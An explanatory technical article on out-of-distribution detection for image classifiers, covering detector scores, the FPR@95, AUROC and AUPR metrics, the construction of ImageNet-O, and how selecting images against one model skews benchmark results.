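# ImageNet-O, texture, noise and colonoscopy images as tests of out-of-distribution detectors

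## How out-of-distribution detectors work and how they are scored

An image classifier assigns every picture to one class from a fixed list. Suppose the list holds 200 kinds of everyday objects and animals, and the classifier receives a frame from a colonoscopy video. It still returns one of the 200 classes with a percentage, because its last step divides a probability of 100% among the classes and the list has no entry for "none of these". Out-of-distribution detection, a branch of machine learning, aims to catch such images. A detector computes one extra number for each image, and if that number falls below a threshold, the system rejects the image instead of labeling it.

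The confidence percentage is a poor guide to whether the label means anything. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which labeled the noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%. They also found that confidence on foreign images, even when high, tends to be lower than confidence on images the classifier gets right, so a threshold can help tell them apart. Much of the later work looks for other numbers that separate the two groups better.

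Researchers test out-of-distribution detectors on images that belong to none of the classes the classifier was trained on. These include photographs selected because a classifier misclassified them with high confidence (ImageNet-O), close-ups of textures, computer-generated noise, colonoscopy frames, and microscope images of colorectal tissue. The same detector can perform very well on one of these collections and worse than chance on another.

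### Which images are out-of-distribution

An image is in-distribution (ID) for a classifier if it belongs to one of the classes the classifier learned to recognise, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it contains no object of any of those classes. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a car shown to a classifier of pets. The same car is ID for a classifier of vehicles, so whether an image is OOD depends on the classifier's classes.

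The term "out-of-distribution" is a little misleading, because in the statistical sense a photograph of a familiar object taken at night also comes from a different distribution. Researchers therefore distinguish semantic shift, where the images show something that fits no trained class, from covariate shift, where the images look different but the trained classes still apply. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes: a bicycle is a semantic shift for a system trained without a bicycle class, and night-time is a covariate shift for a system trained on daytime pictures. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists the imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group among the covariates in medical imaging.

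*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) formally defines covariate shift and semantic shift for an image $x$ with label $y$. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes, $P_{tr}(x) \neq P_{te}(x)$, but the relation between image and label stays the same, $P_{tr}(y|x) = P_{te}(y|x)$. Under semantic shift, the training and test labels do not overlap. A classifier may still be right under covariate shift, for example about a dark photograph of a known object, but under semantic shift every answer it can give is wrong. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that the model should make no prediction under semantic shift.

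Images in real test sets rarely differ from the training data in only one way. A colonoscopy frame has new content, but it also has lighting, colours and optics that few ordinary photographs share, and a detector that flags it may be responding to either. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, warn that even in carefully checked sets of ordinary photographs, a detector may exploit a difference in source between the OOD and ID images.

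People also sort OOD images into near OOD, which closely resemble the training classes, and far OOD, which hardly resemble them. Post-hoc detectors, which work on a finished classifier without retraining it, are now highly effective on far OOD images but noticeably weaker on near ones, according to *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026). Part of this gap is built into the definitions, because the widely used OpenOOD benchmark suite separates near from far for ImageNet by measured detection difficulty rather than by strict semantic similarity, as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) counts texture photographs as far OOD and adds two more groups: an "extreme" one, made up of handwritten digits and small grey pictures of clothing, and a synthetic one.

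### From pixels to a detector score

A classifier such as ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that has served as the field's workhorse for years, processes an image in three stages that matter here. The body of the network turns the pixels into a feature vector $z$, which for ResNet-50 has 2,048 entries. The final layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix and adds a bias, $v = Wz + b$, which yields one raw output, or logit, per class. The softmax function then converts the $K$ logits into probabilities:

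$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{v_k}}$$

Both of the later stages discard information. With 200 classes, the final layer reduces 2,048 features to 200 logits, so the features can change in many directions without changing any logit. The softmax then discards the overall level of the logits, since adding 5 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Much of the literature on detector scores amounts to a debate over which of this discarded information to use.

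The table gives each score with its sign set so that higher means more ID-like.

| Score | Formula | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| MSP (maximum softmax probability) | $\max_k \pi_k$ | softmax |
| Softmax entropy, negated | $\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k$ | softmax |
| Energy | $\log \sum_k e^{v_k}$ | logits |
| Feature norm | $\lVert z \rVert_1$ | features |
| Residual | $-\lVert z^{P^\perp} \rVert_2$ | features |
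| Mahalanobis | $-\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$ | features |
| ViM (virtual-logit matching) | $\log \sum_k e^{v_k} - c\,\lVert z^{P^\perp} \rVert_2$ | logits and features |
| GradNorm | $\lVert \pi - 1/K \rVert_1 \cdot \lVert z \rVert_1$ | softmax and features |

MSP, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, is the classifier's confidence in its top class. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the classes. The feature norm is the sum of the features' absolute values. The idea is that familiar images produce larger activations in the network. GradNorm, which its inventors named for its derivation from gradients, multiplies that norm by the distance between the softmax output and a uniform distribution.

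Energy needs a closer look, because it is the main rival to MSP in what follows. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define energy with the opposite sign, so that low energy means a familiar image, and then use its negative as the score. The relation to MSP takes one line:

$$\log \max_k \pi_k = v_{\max} - \log \sum_k e^{v_k}$$

The logarithm of MSP is thus the top logit minus the Energy score. Familiar images tend to have both a high top logit and a high Energy score, so the subtraction cancels much of what they share. Liu and colleagues show this with a photograph from CIFAR-10, the small-image dataset used to train their classifier, and an OOD image of a house number. The softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, too close to tell the images apart, while the Energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

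They also argue that Energy tracks how probable an input is under the training data, but this claim is weaker. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit of an image leaves the loss unchanged but shifts the image's Energy by that amount, so the loss alone does not determine Energy. Trained networks usually give familiar images a higher Energy, but this is an empirical pattern that may not hold on a given test set.

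Residual, introduced in *ViM* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), works one stage earlier, on the feature vectors. It takes the feature vectors of the training images, shifts the origin so that the bias term disappears, and finds the directions along which these vectors mostly extend (the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$ with the largest eigenvalues, where the rows of $X$ are the shifted feature vectors). Those directions span the principal subspace $P$. The method then splits a new image's feature vector into a part inside $P$ and a remainder $z^{P^\perp}$ outside it. A long remainder means that the network's features combine in a way that training images seldom produced. For ResNet-50, Xia and Bouganis keep 1,000 of the 2,048 directions. The calculation doesn't use classes, so Residual measures whether the features look unusual, regardless of which class the image resembles.

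ViM adds the class information back in. Wang and colleagues rescale the length $r$ of the remainder by a constant $c$ and treat the result as the logit of an imaginary extra class, "OOD". The softmax probability of this virtual class is

$$\frac{e^{cr}}{\sum_k e^{v_k} + e^{cr}}$$

which grows whenever $cr - \log \sum_k e^{v_k}$ grows. Only the ranking of images matters for detection, so one can drop the fraction and keep the difference, and with the sign reversed that gives the formula in the table. ViM is Energy minus a scaled Residual length. The constant $c$ is the average top logit divided by the average remainder length over training images, which puts the two terms on the same scale. If Residual goes badly wrong on some kind of image, ViM inherits the error at that scale.

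*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Mahalanobis score. It computes the mean feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, then takes the distance from the new image's features to the nearest class mean. The distance uses the inverse of $\Sigma$, so differences count more in directions where features of the same class vary little. The score has several versions, and their results can differ widely. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD images, the plain formula wrongly accepted about 45% of the house numbers as in-distribution. Adding a small perturbation to each input and combining scores from several layers reduced this to below 4%. Xia and Bouganis use only the final features.

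Their own proposal, SIRC (softmax information retaining combination), takes a softmax score $S_1$ as the main signal and a feature score $S_2$ as a correction:

$$C = -(S_1^{\max} - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right)$$

The constant $a$ is three standard deviations below the ID average of $S_2$, and $b$ is one over that standard deviation. For an image with a typical $S_2$, the exponential is about 0.05, so the combination behaves almost like $S_1$ alone. The second bracket becomes very large and lowers the score only when $S_2$ falls far below its usual range.

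When Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 21 detectors in September 2026, they still included MSP, Energy, Mahalanobis and ViM, alongside refined variants.

### FPR@95, AUROC and AUPR on ten images

Turning a detector's score into a decision requires a threshold. Researchers usually set it so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images. They use only ID images for this because they don't know in advance which OOD images will turn up. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts at that threshold, so lower is better.

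Here are ten invented MSP scores, for six ID images and four OOD ones.

| Image | MSP |
|---|---|
| ID, classified correctly | 0.99 |
| ID, classified correctly | 0.96 |
| ID, classified correctly | 0.91 |
| **OOD** | 0.83 |
| ID, classified correctly | 0.78 |
| **OOD** | 0.60 |
| ID, misclassified | 0.55 |
| **OOD** | 0.47 |
| ID, misclassified | 0.42 |
| **OOD** | 0.30 |

Accepting five of the six ID images would give only 83%, so reaching 95% means accepting all six, which puts the threshold at 0.42. Three of the four OOD images score at least that much, so FPR@95 is 75%. (With thousands of test images, the threshold can reject the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images, but the procedure is the same.) One or two low-scoring ID images determine the result, so the metric varies more than one would like.

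AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image; 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The ten images form 6 × 4 = 24 ID–OOD pairs, and the ID image scores higher in 18 of them, so AUROC is also 75%, though the match is a coincidence. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Liu and colleagues, with house numbers as the OOD set, Energy had a much lower FPR@95 than MSP (35.59% against 48.49%) but a slightly worse AUROC (90.96% against 91.89%). The two metrics can disagree because FPR@95 depends on one threshold in the lower tail of the ID scores, while AUROC averages over all thresholds.

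AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on which group counts as positive. With ID as positive and a threshold of 0.42, recall (the share of ID images accepted) is 100% and precision (the share of accepted images that are ID) is six out of nine. At a threshold of 0.91, recall falls to 50% and precision rises to 100%. AUPR summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. An AUPR is close to meaningless without its chance level, which equals the share of positives in the test data. In this example that is 60% with ID as positive and 40% with OOD as positive. For one detector on CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of scenes, Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUROC of 95%, an AUPR of 89% with ID as positive (chance level 33%) and an AUPR of 97% with OOD as positive (chance level 67%).

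Papers define FPR@95 in two ways. The convention above goes back at least to *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), whose method cut the rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. Other papers, such as *MorphSNN* (2026), treat OOD as the positive class and report the share of *ID* images that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD images. In the ten-image example above, catching all four OOD images means rejecting every image that scores 0.83 or lower, including three of the six ID images, so this version of FPR@95 is 50% instead of 75%.

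### The experiments of Xia and Bouganis

Most comparisons of detectors use a few broadly similar collections of photographs. In two 2022 papers, Guoxuan Xia and Christos-Savvas Bouganis of Imperial College London instead ran the same detectors on nine OOD sets that have very little in common. The papers are the SIRC paper and *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which examines whether disagreement among several copies of a network reveals OOD images.

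Both use the same set-up. The ID data is ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 classes from ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of 1,000 object classes (these 200 are not the ones behind ImageNet-O). Five ResNet-50 networks were trained on it, each with a different random seed, for 90 epochs with ordinary settings. On average they misclassify 19.01% of the ID test images, which affects much of what follows.

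The nine OOD sets are:

- Near-ImageNet-200, from other ImageNet-1K classes that resemble the 200
- Caltech-45, object categories from an older collection
- OpenImage-O, varied web photographs that people checked by hand
- iNaturalist, photographs of living species
- Textures, pictures of surfaces and patterns
- Colonoscopy, frames from videos of lesions in the gut
- Colorectal, microscope images of tissue from human colorectal cancer
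- Noise, random pixel values
- ImageNet-O, photographs about which a trained network was confidently wrong

Xia and Bouganis left out several other popular datasets after finding in-distribution images in them. For part of the analysis, they group the first four datasets as "close" and Textures, Colonoscopy, Colorectal and Noise as "far". They made this grouping by eye and don't claim it is more rigorous than that. ImageNet-O is in neither group.

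Detector results can vary widely between networks that differ only in their random seed. Over five such networks, MSP accepts an average of 53.16% ± 9.0 points of Colonoscopy frames, where ± is two standard deviations, and Energy accepts 28.66% ± 12.1. On Noise, the spread for Energy reaches ±23.3 points. A gap of a few points between two detectors on such a set is therefore weak evidence that one is better if it was measured on a single network.

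The same results show that a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many out-of-distribution images. MSP has an AUROC of 90.67% on Colonoscopy but fails to flag more than half the frames. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested that an AUROC of 90% or more is "excellent", though they called the scale debatable.

### Two ways of counting

In the SIRC paper, the same detector on the same architecture accepts 26.52% of the same Colonoscopy frames, instead of 53.16%. The rates differ because the two papers use different positives.

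The ensemble paper, like most of the field, treats all ID images as positives. The SIRC paper treats only correctly classified ID images as positives and counts misclassified ones separately, as images the detector should reject. The reason is that little is lost by rejecting an image the classifier would get wrong, such as a violin it would call a cello, so a detector should not have to lower its threshold to keep it.

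In the example of ten invented images, removing the two misclassified ID images leaves 0.78 as the lowest ID score. With the threshold set there, the detector accepts only one of the four OOD images as ID, and FPR@95 falls from 75% to 25%.

The measured results follow the same pattern. Out of every 100 ID images, the ResNet-50 networks classify about 81 correctly and 19 incorrectly. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the correctly classified images, MSP also accepts 52.13% of the misclassified ones, so it accepts 77 correct images and 10 wrong ones, or 87 in total. If the threshold is set on all ID images instead, the detector must accept 95. Even if it accepted all 81 correct images, it would still need 14 of the 19 wrong ones, or 74% instead of 52%. Misclassified images have low confidence, so the threshold has to drop a long way to include them, and the detector then also accepts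 the colonoscopy frames with scores in that range.

The choice also changes how detectors compare with each other. These are FPR@95 figures in percent, averaged over the five networks.

| OOD set | MSP, all ID | MSP, correct only | Energy, all ID | Energy, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 53.16 | 26.52 | 28.66 | 14.19 |
| iNaturalist | 60.83 | 33.21 | 46.18 | 31.70 |
| Near-ImageNet-200 | 82.21 | 59.74 | 82.57 | 68.70 |
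| Mean of all nine | 66.55 | 43.25 | 47.71 | 35.32 |

On iNaturalist, Energy leads MSP by almost 15 points on the all-ID count but by only 1.5 on the correct-only count. On Near-ImageNet-200, the two tie on the all-ID count and MSP clearly wins on the correct-only count. Xia and Bouganis explain that much of Energy's advantage comes from scoring misclassified ID images almost as highly as correctly classified ones (it accepts 69.79% of them at the correct-only threshold), and a smaller part comes from giving OOD images lower scores. Whether that is a strength depends on whether the detector should accept misclassified ID images. On colonoscopy images, Energy stays well ahead on both counts.

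Both counts are valid, and the ambiguity goes back to the original baseline paper, where Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the positives in one passage as the correctly classified ID images and in another as all test images. More recent work sometimes reports both. Across 56 differently trained ResNet-50 models, Krumpl and colleagues found that MSP reaches an AUROC of 90.72% for separating OOD images from correctly classified ID images, but only 67.70% for separating them from misclassified ones. The AUROC of GRAM, a detector based on feature statistics from many layers of the network, is almost the same in both cases (89.67% and 89.66%).

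Xia and Bouganis used the correct-only count in their tables of results for Residual, ViM and GradNorm on each OOD set. Their FPR@95 and AUROC figures below use that count unless marked "all-ID count". Other groups generally use all ID images, so subtracting one kind of figure from the other is not meaningful.

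## How ImageNet-O was built

Before ImageNet-O, nobody had collected OOD images specifically for ImageNet classifiers. Researchers used images such as close-ups from the Describable Textures Dataset, scenes from Places365, and computer-generated blobs. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) objected that such images differ from ImageNet photographs in many ways besides their content, and that a detector could spot some of them from "local image statistics alone".

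Local image statistics describe small patches of an image, such as how closely neighbouring pixels match. In a photograph of a dog, the next pixel usually has nearly the same colour, while in random noise it could have any colour. A detector that measured only this would flag every noise image without using anything the classifier had learned about dogs. Its perfect score would not show how it handles a clear photograph of an unfamiliar animal. The paper reports no experiment to support this objection, which applies better to noise and blobs than to Places365, whose images are ordinary photographs. The objection still explains the design of ImageNet-O, which changes what the images show and as little else as possible.

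### From 14 million images to 2,000

Hendrycks and colleagues started with ImageNet-22K, which contains ImageNet-1K and has about 14 million images in roughly 21,000 classes. Most papers now call it ImageNet-21K. They first deleted every image from the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. This removed the triceratops images, for example, but kept those of T-Rex, the photosphere (the visible surface of the sun) and verdigris (the green crust that forms on copper).

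They then ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining images and used its MSP as the detector score. A classifier with no T-Rex class should have low confidence in its prediction for a T-Rex image. They discarded the images on which the ResNet-50 had low confidence and kept those it assigned to an ImageNet-1K class with high confidence. The paper gives no cutoff for "high". This step makes the set hard by design for MSP on that network, so every score on the set is harder to interpret.

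In the last step, graduate students memorised the trained classes and spent several months choosing images by hand for ImageNet-O and its sister set, ImageNet-A. Ordinary annotators would have struggled with this work, because many ImageNet photographs show several objects and each picture had to be checked against hundreds of classes. Basart (2021), a co-author of the paper, explains in the thesis *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* that a "high-quality" image had to show a single, recognisable instance of its class. The finished ImageNet-O contains 2,000 images.

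The source was chosen to keep image style constant. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) describes how the makers of ImageNet searched the web for variations of each class's keywords, then had people check that the pictures fitted the definition. The T-Rex and triceratops pictures both came through this process, so a detector can't easily separate them by their origin. But sharing a source also means that deleting 1,000 labels does not remove every picture of an object seen in training, because the class names come from WordNet, a database of English words whose categories nest and overlap.

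Nor did the new set leave textures behind entirely. Verdigris is a coating, and a close-up of it could pass for a texture photograph.

### The 200 in-distribution classes

Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes as the ID classes for the test. They say only that these cover most of ImageNet-1K's broad categories. The list leans heavily towards man-made objects, such as the abacus, corkscrew, manhole cover and waffle iron. Only 16 of the 200 classes are animals, and none is a dog breed, although ImageNet-1K has separate classes for breeds as similar as Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

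The list also includes classes that are easy to confuse, such as medicine chest, pill bottle and Band Aid. Given a photograph of a medicine chest, the classifier may split its confidence between several of these classes, which lowers the photograph's MSP score and makes it look more like an OOD image. Basart describes this effect for large class lists in general.

The builders removed all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes from the source, although removing the chosen 200 would have been enough for a 200-class classifier. ImageNet-O can therefore also be used to test a classifier trained on all of ImageNet-1K, or on a different subset, such as the ImageNet-200 of Xia and Bouganis. Images of the other 800 classes can also be used for training, and Basart suggests using them for Outlier Exposure, a method that trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on sample outliers.

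### ImageNet-A, the sister set

The same paper introduced ImageNet-A, which people easily confuse with ImageNet-O. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs of objects from its own list of 200 trained classes. A detector should reject ImageNet-O images but accept ImageNet-A images, so that the classifier can name the object.

The filter for ImageNet-A worked the other way round, removing images that ResNet-50 networks classified correctly. For the dragonfly class, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs from the nature website iNaturalist, and the filter left 8,925. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear, which reduced the set to 1,452. The students picked 80 of these.

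*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) attributes part of the difficulty to large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds, such as a stingray lying on a shore. Using an object-detection model to locate the object raised one network's accuracy from 7.43% to 22.31%. Locating the object would not help a classifier that has no T-Rex class to identify a T-Rex, because none of its possible answers would be correct.

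### Why guessing scores 16.67%

Hendrycks and colleagues report detection results on ImageNet-O as AUPR, with the OOD images as the positive class, so precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD.

The ID images come from the ImageNet-1K validation set, which has 50,000 images, or 50 per class. For 200 classes that makes 10,000. A detector that assigns random scores flags a random sample of the combined pool, so at any threshold the expected precision is simply the share of OOD images in that pool:

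$$\frac{2{,}000}{2{,}000 + 10{,}000} = \frac{1}{6} \approx 16.67\%$$

A random detector's precision is 16.67% at every recall, so its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) is also 16.67%. With ID images as positives, its AUPR would be 83.33%. With all 50,000 validation images and OOD as positive, chance would fall to 2,000 out of 52,000, or 3.8%. Two AUPR figures for ImageNet-O are therefore comparable only if they use the same positive class and the same number of ID images. The chance level of AUROC does not depend on the number of ID images, which is one reason to prefer AUROC here.

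AUPR also makes below-chance results look milder than they are. Suppose a detector gives every OOD image a more ID-like score than any ID image. It flags all 10,000 ID images before the first OOD one, so its precision when it reaches the $k$-th OOD image is $k/(10{,}000+k)$. Averaging this over all 2,000 OOD images gives an AUPR of 8.8%. The worst possible ranking therefore scores less than 8 points below random guessing, while a perfect ranking scores more than 83 points above it.

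### Models that have already seen a T-Rex

Hendrycks and colleagues advise training only on the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, because ImageNet-O "becomes trivial if models train on ImageNet-22K". A network trained on the full collection has seen the ImageNet-O photographs with their correct labels, so it could reject a photograph of a T-Rex because it recognises the T-Rex. Basart raises a related worry that classifiers with a "background" class for everything else might put ImageNet-O images there. He left such classifiers out of the tests because ImageNet has no background class.

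Contrary to the advice, many of today's strong image models are pretrained on ImageNet-21K or even larger web collections, then fine-tuned on the 1,000 classes. A T-Rex photograph is still OOD for the finished classifier, but the pretraining data may have included similar photographs.

In the original paper, pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped surprisingly little. A ResNet-50 pretrained on it and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K had an AUPR of 21.86%, up from 16.20% without the pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues discount even this gain because ImageNet-21K overlaps with ImageNet-O, but 5 points above chance is far from trivial. The gain was probably small because MSP uses only the final class probabilities, which no longer include a T-Rex class after fine-tuning.

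Newer models do much better. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran their 21 detectors on eight models, all ultimately trained on ImageNet-1K. The table shows FPR@95 in percent (all-ID count) for five of these models. Each figure comes from the detector that did best on that set, so the results are somewhat optimistic. The last column is for NINCO, a test set of 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues individually checked for ImageNet-1K objects.

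| Model | Training before the final fit to ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-O | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 69.2 | 59.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K with labels | 31.9 | 24.2 |
| DINOv2-g | 142 million images without labels | 30.6 | 29.3 |
| DINOv3-7B | 1.7 billion images without labels | 30.6 | 18.1 |
| EVA02-L | self-supervised, then ImageNet-21K with labels | 18.0 | 16.9 |

EVA02-L's training on the test images probably doesn't explain all of the fall in error on ImageNet-O, from 69.2% to 18.0%. The error falls almost as steeply on NINCO, from 59.4% to 16.9%, even though only one of NINCO's 64 classes comes from ImageNet-21K and 35 come from a collection of species chosen to lie outside it. Much of the improvement on ImageNet-O therefore probably reflects better features in general, but the comparison can't show exactly how much because the models also differ in size and design.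 The two DINO models trained without labels, but they may still have seen the same photographs.

Even with broader pretraining, some ID and OOD images remain hard to tell apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared twelve models of different sizes and pretraining methods on ImageNet-OOD, another test set drawn from ImageNet-21K. As the models and their training data grew, their features became better at separating ID from OOD images, but only very slowly. Even for the largest DINOv2 model, a linear classifier they trained on both ID and OOD features scored more than 5 points below a perfect AUROC on held-out images.

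Vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with text, show more directly what happens when a model has already learned about the test classes. They classify an image by comparing it with written class names. When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave eight such models only the 1,000 ImageNet-1K names and used the equivalent of MSP, the models accepted an average of 60.8% of ImageNet-O. Adding a large list of other names, from WordNet and a language model, reduced this to 47.6%. Adding the correct names of the test images reduced it to 19.0%. No real detector could have that last list, but the result shows that these models already contained much of the information needed to reject the images, which a score based only on the trained classes does not use.

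Overlap with the training data can also distort the ID side of the test. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) examined a CLIP-style model trained on LAION, a large set of captioned web images. The model's accuracy was about 14 points higher on ImageNet validation images with near-copies in LAION than on the rest. Some of that gap may arise because images with many copies online are easier to classify. But if training on near-copies also raises the model's confidence on ID images, a detector will separate them better from ImageNet-O, even if the training data contained no ImageNet-O images.

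A low error rate on ImageNet-O is still useful evidence for a detector meant for holiday photographs. Such a detector may well benefit from broad pretraining in the way the test rewards, because the unfamiliar objects it meets will mostly be common on the web. The score is much weaker evidence for specialised images. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) recommends testing CLIP-based detectors on pathology slides and satellite images instead of everyday objects, which CLIP has already seen. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested detectors on high-resolution industrial images of a kind that rarely appears online. Three CLIP-based detectors that had done well on everyday photographs did not do as well on its task built around almonds.

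## What selecting images against one model does to ImageNet-O scores

Hendrycks and colleagues filtered ImageNet-22K for ImageNet-O using one network, a ResNet-50, and one detector score, MSP. A detector that accepts 60% of ImageNet-O therefore accepts 60% of a small, hand-picked group of images on which MSP with that ResNet-50 had already failed. A detector that does badly on these images shares a weakness with the one used to select them. But the paper doesn't report what share of the source images passed the filter, so ImageNet-O scores can't be used to estimate how often either detector fails on photographs of unfamiliar things in general.

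### A toy model of the filter

Suppose two equally good classifiers process the same large pool of OOD photographs. For each photograph, let $X$ be the first classifier's confidence and $Y$ the second's, both normally distributed and rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. $X$ and $Y$ have a correlation of 0.6, so a photograph that gets high confidence from one classifier often gets it from the other. Suppose we then keep only the photographs with $X > 2$, the top 2.3% for the first classifier.

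The first classifier's average confidence on the photographs that remain is

$$E[X \mid X>2] = \frac{\varphi(2)}{1-\Phi(2)} \approx 2.37$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. For the second classifier, write $Y = 0.6X + 0.8\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the part of $Y$ that has nothing to do with $X$. Selecting on $X$ leaves the average of $\varepsilon$ at zero, so

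$$E[Y \mid X>2] = 0.6 \times 2.37 \approx 1.42$$

The second classifier was not used to select these photographs, but its average confidence on them is 1.42 standard deviations above normal. The share on which its confidence is more than 2 standard deviations above normal rises from 2.3% to about 24%. People say that adversarially selected images "transfer" to other models when this happens, and it requires only a moderate correlation between the two classifiers' confidence.

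But 1.42 is also much less than 2.37. A ranking based on the selected photographs would put the second classifier far ahead of the first, even though the two are equally good by assumption. That lead comes entirely from the choice of classifier used to filter the photographs.

The same arithmetic applies to two scores computed from a single network. If $X$ is MSP and $Y$ is another score, the filter lowers $Y$'s performance less when $Y$ is less correlated with MSP. A new detector could therefore beat MSP on ImageNet-O without being any better on unselected images. The exact numbers mean little, because real confidences aren't normally distributed and the builders also picked images by hand, but neither of these removes the two effects.

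### Transfer in the original results

Images selected because they fooled one model might not have fooled others. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an example from language processing, where questions that the language model BERT got wrong were not reliably difficult for the weaker GPT-1. But their own images fooled every family of classifier they tried. Their AUPR figures for MSP, now of historical interest only, treat OOD images as the positive class and have a chance level of 16.67%.

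| Model | AUPR on ImageNet-O (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pretrained on Places365 | 14.88 |
| ResNet-18 | 15.23 |
| AlexNet | 15.44 |
| DenseNet-121 | 16.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 16.20 |
| VGG-19 | 16.80 |
| ResNet-152 | 18.00 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 21.86 |
| Res2Net-152 (a ResNet with redesigned blocks) | 23.90 |
| DeiT-base (a vision Transformer) | 24.8 |

The ResNet-50 in the table is a fresh copy that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch, so its score does not show the full drop for the network used to filter the images. The sister set ImageNet-A gives an idea of the difference. The fresh copy classifies 2.17% of its images correctly, while Li and colleagues measured 0.00% for a pretrained ResNet-50, as expected if that network was the filter. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of normal photographs from these classes right, so almost all of the weakness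 carried over to the retrained copy. In terms of the toy model, two copies of the same architecture correlate very strongly.

Pretraining on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, was in effect an attempt to lower that correlation. Earlier work had found that networks trained on scenes learn different filters from networks trained on ImageNet, with more units that respond to objects and fewer that respond to textures. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore thought that such a network might make different mistakes. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on Places365 and fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1K, and its AUPR was slightly lower than without the pretraining. The fine-tuning may have brought back the usual mistakes, or the network may have been a worse detector.

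Changing the architecture helped more. Making networks wider or deeper and using newer building blocks all raised the score. Within the ResNet family, each larger network scored higher than the one before, from 15.23% with 18 layers to 18.00% with 152. Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images, hardly helped.

Replacing MSP didn't help either. MaxLogit, which uses the largest logit without the softmax, lowered DenseNet-121's score from 16.1% to 15.8% and raised one large network's from 20.5% to 20.6%. Over more than ten models, it was slightly worse than MSP. An extra branch trained to estimate the network's own confidence reached only 14.3%, and training the network to recognise rotated images as a side task left the score at 16.2%. The toy model suggests that MaxLogit didn't help because a photograph with very high softmax confidence usually has a high top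 logit too, so filtering on one is nearly the same as filtering on the other.

The paper has no control group of unfiltered ImageNet-22K images, so it is hard to tell how much of the low scores comes from the filter and how much from the difficulty of the source. AlexNet, a much older network with little resemblance to a ResNet-50, scores even lower than the ResNet-50, probably because it is generally a poor detector.

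### Other networks and other scores

In Xia and Bouganis's experiments, MSP on a ResNet-50 separates ImageNet-O from ID images with an AUROC of 75.50% (all-ID count), which varies by only ±0.6 points across the five networks. This is far from good, but well above the near-random ranking in the original paper, which used the same architecture and score.

The class lists probably account for much of the difference. ImageNet-O has 2,000 images and the original test has 200 ID classes, or ten images per class, which suggests that Hendrycks and colleagues chose as ID classes the ones the images had been mistaken for. Xia and Bouganis trained their networks on a different set of 200 classes. A network with a corkscrew class may confidently classify a photograph as a corkscrew, while a network without that class may have no close match and so be less confident. If so, the blind spot depends on the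 combination of architecture, score and class list, and changing the class list alone is enough to reduce it.

Some of the effect of selection remains when the classes change. The next table gives FPR@95, in percent and on the correct-only count, from the Xia and Bouganis paper on SIRC. It also lists OpenImage-O, the hand-checked web photographs, for comparison.

| Detector | ImageNet-O | OpenImage-O | Difference |
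|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.78 | 43.55 | +16.2 |
| Softmax entropy | 57.02 | 40.10 | +16.9 |
| Energy | 61.86 | 46.28 | +15.6 |
| GradNorm | 73.88 | 57.80 | +16.1 |
| Feature norm | 84.82 | 71.51 | +13.3 |
| Residual | 78.98 | 86.85 | −7.9 |
| ViM | 46.15 | 43.84 | +2.3 |

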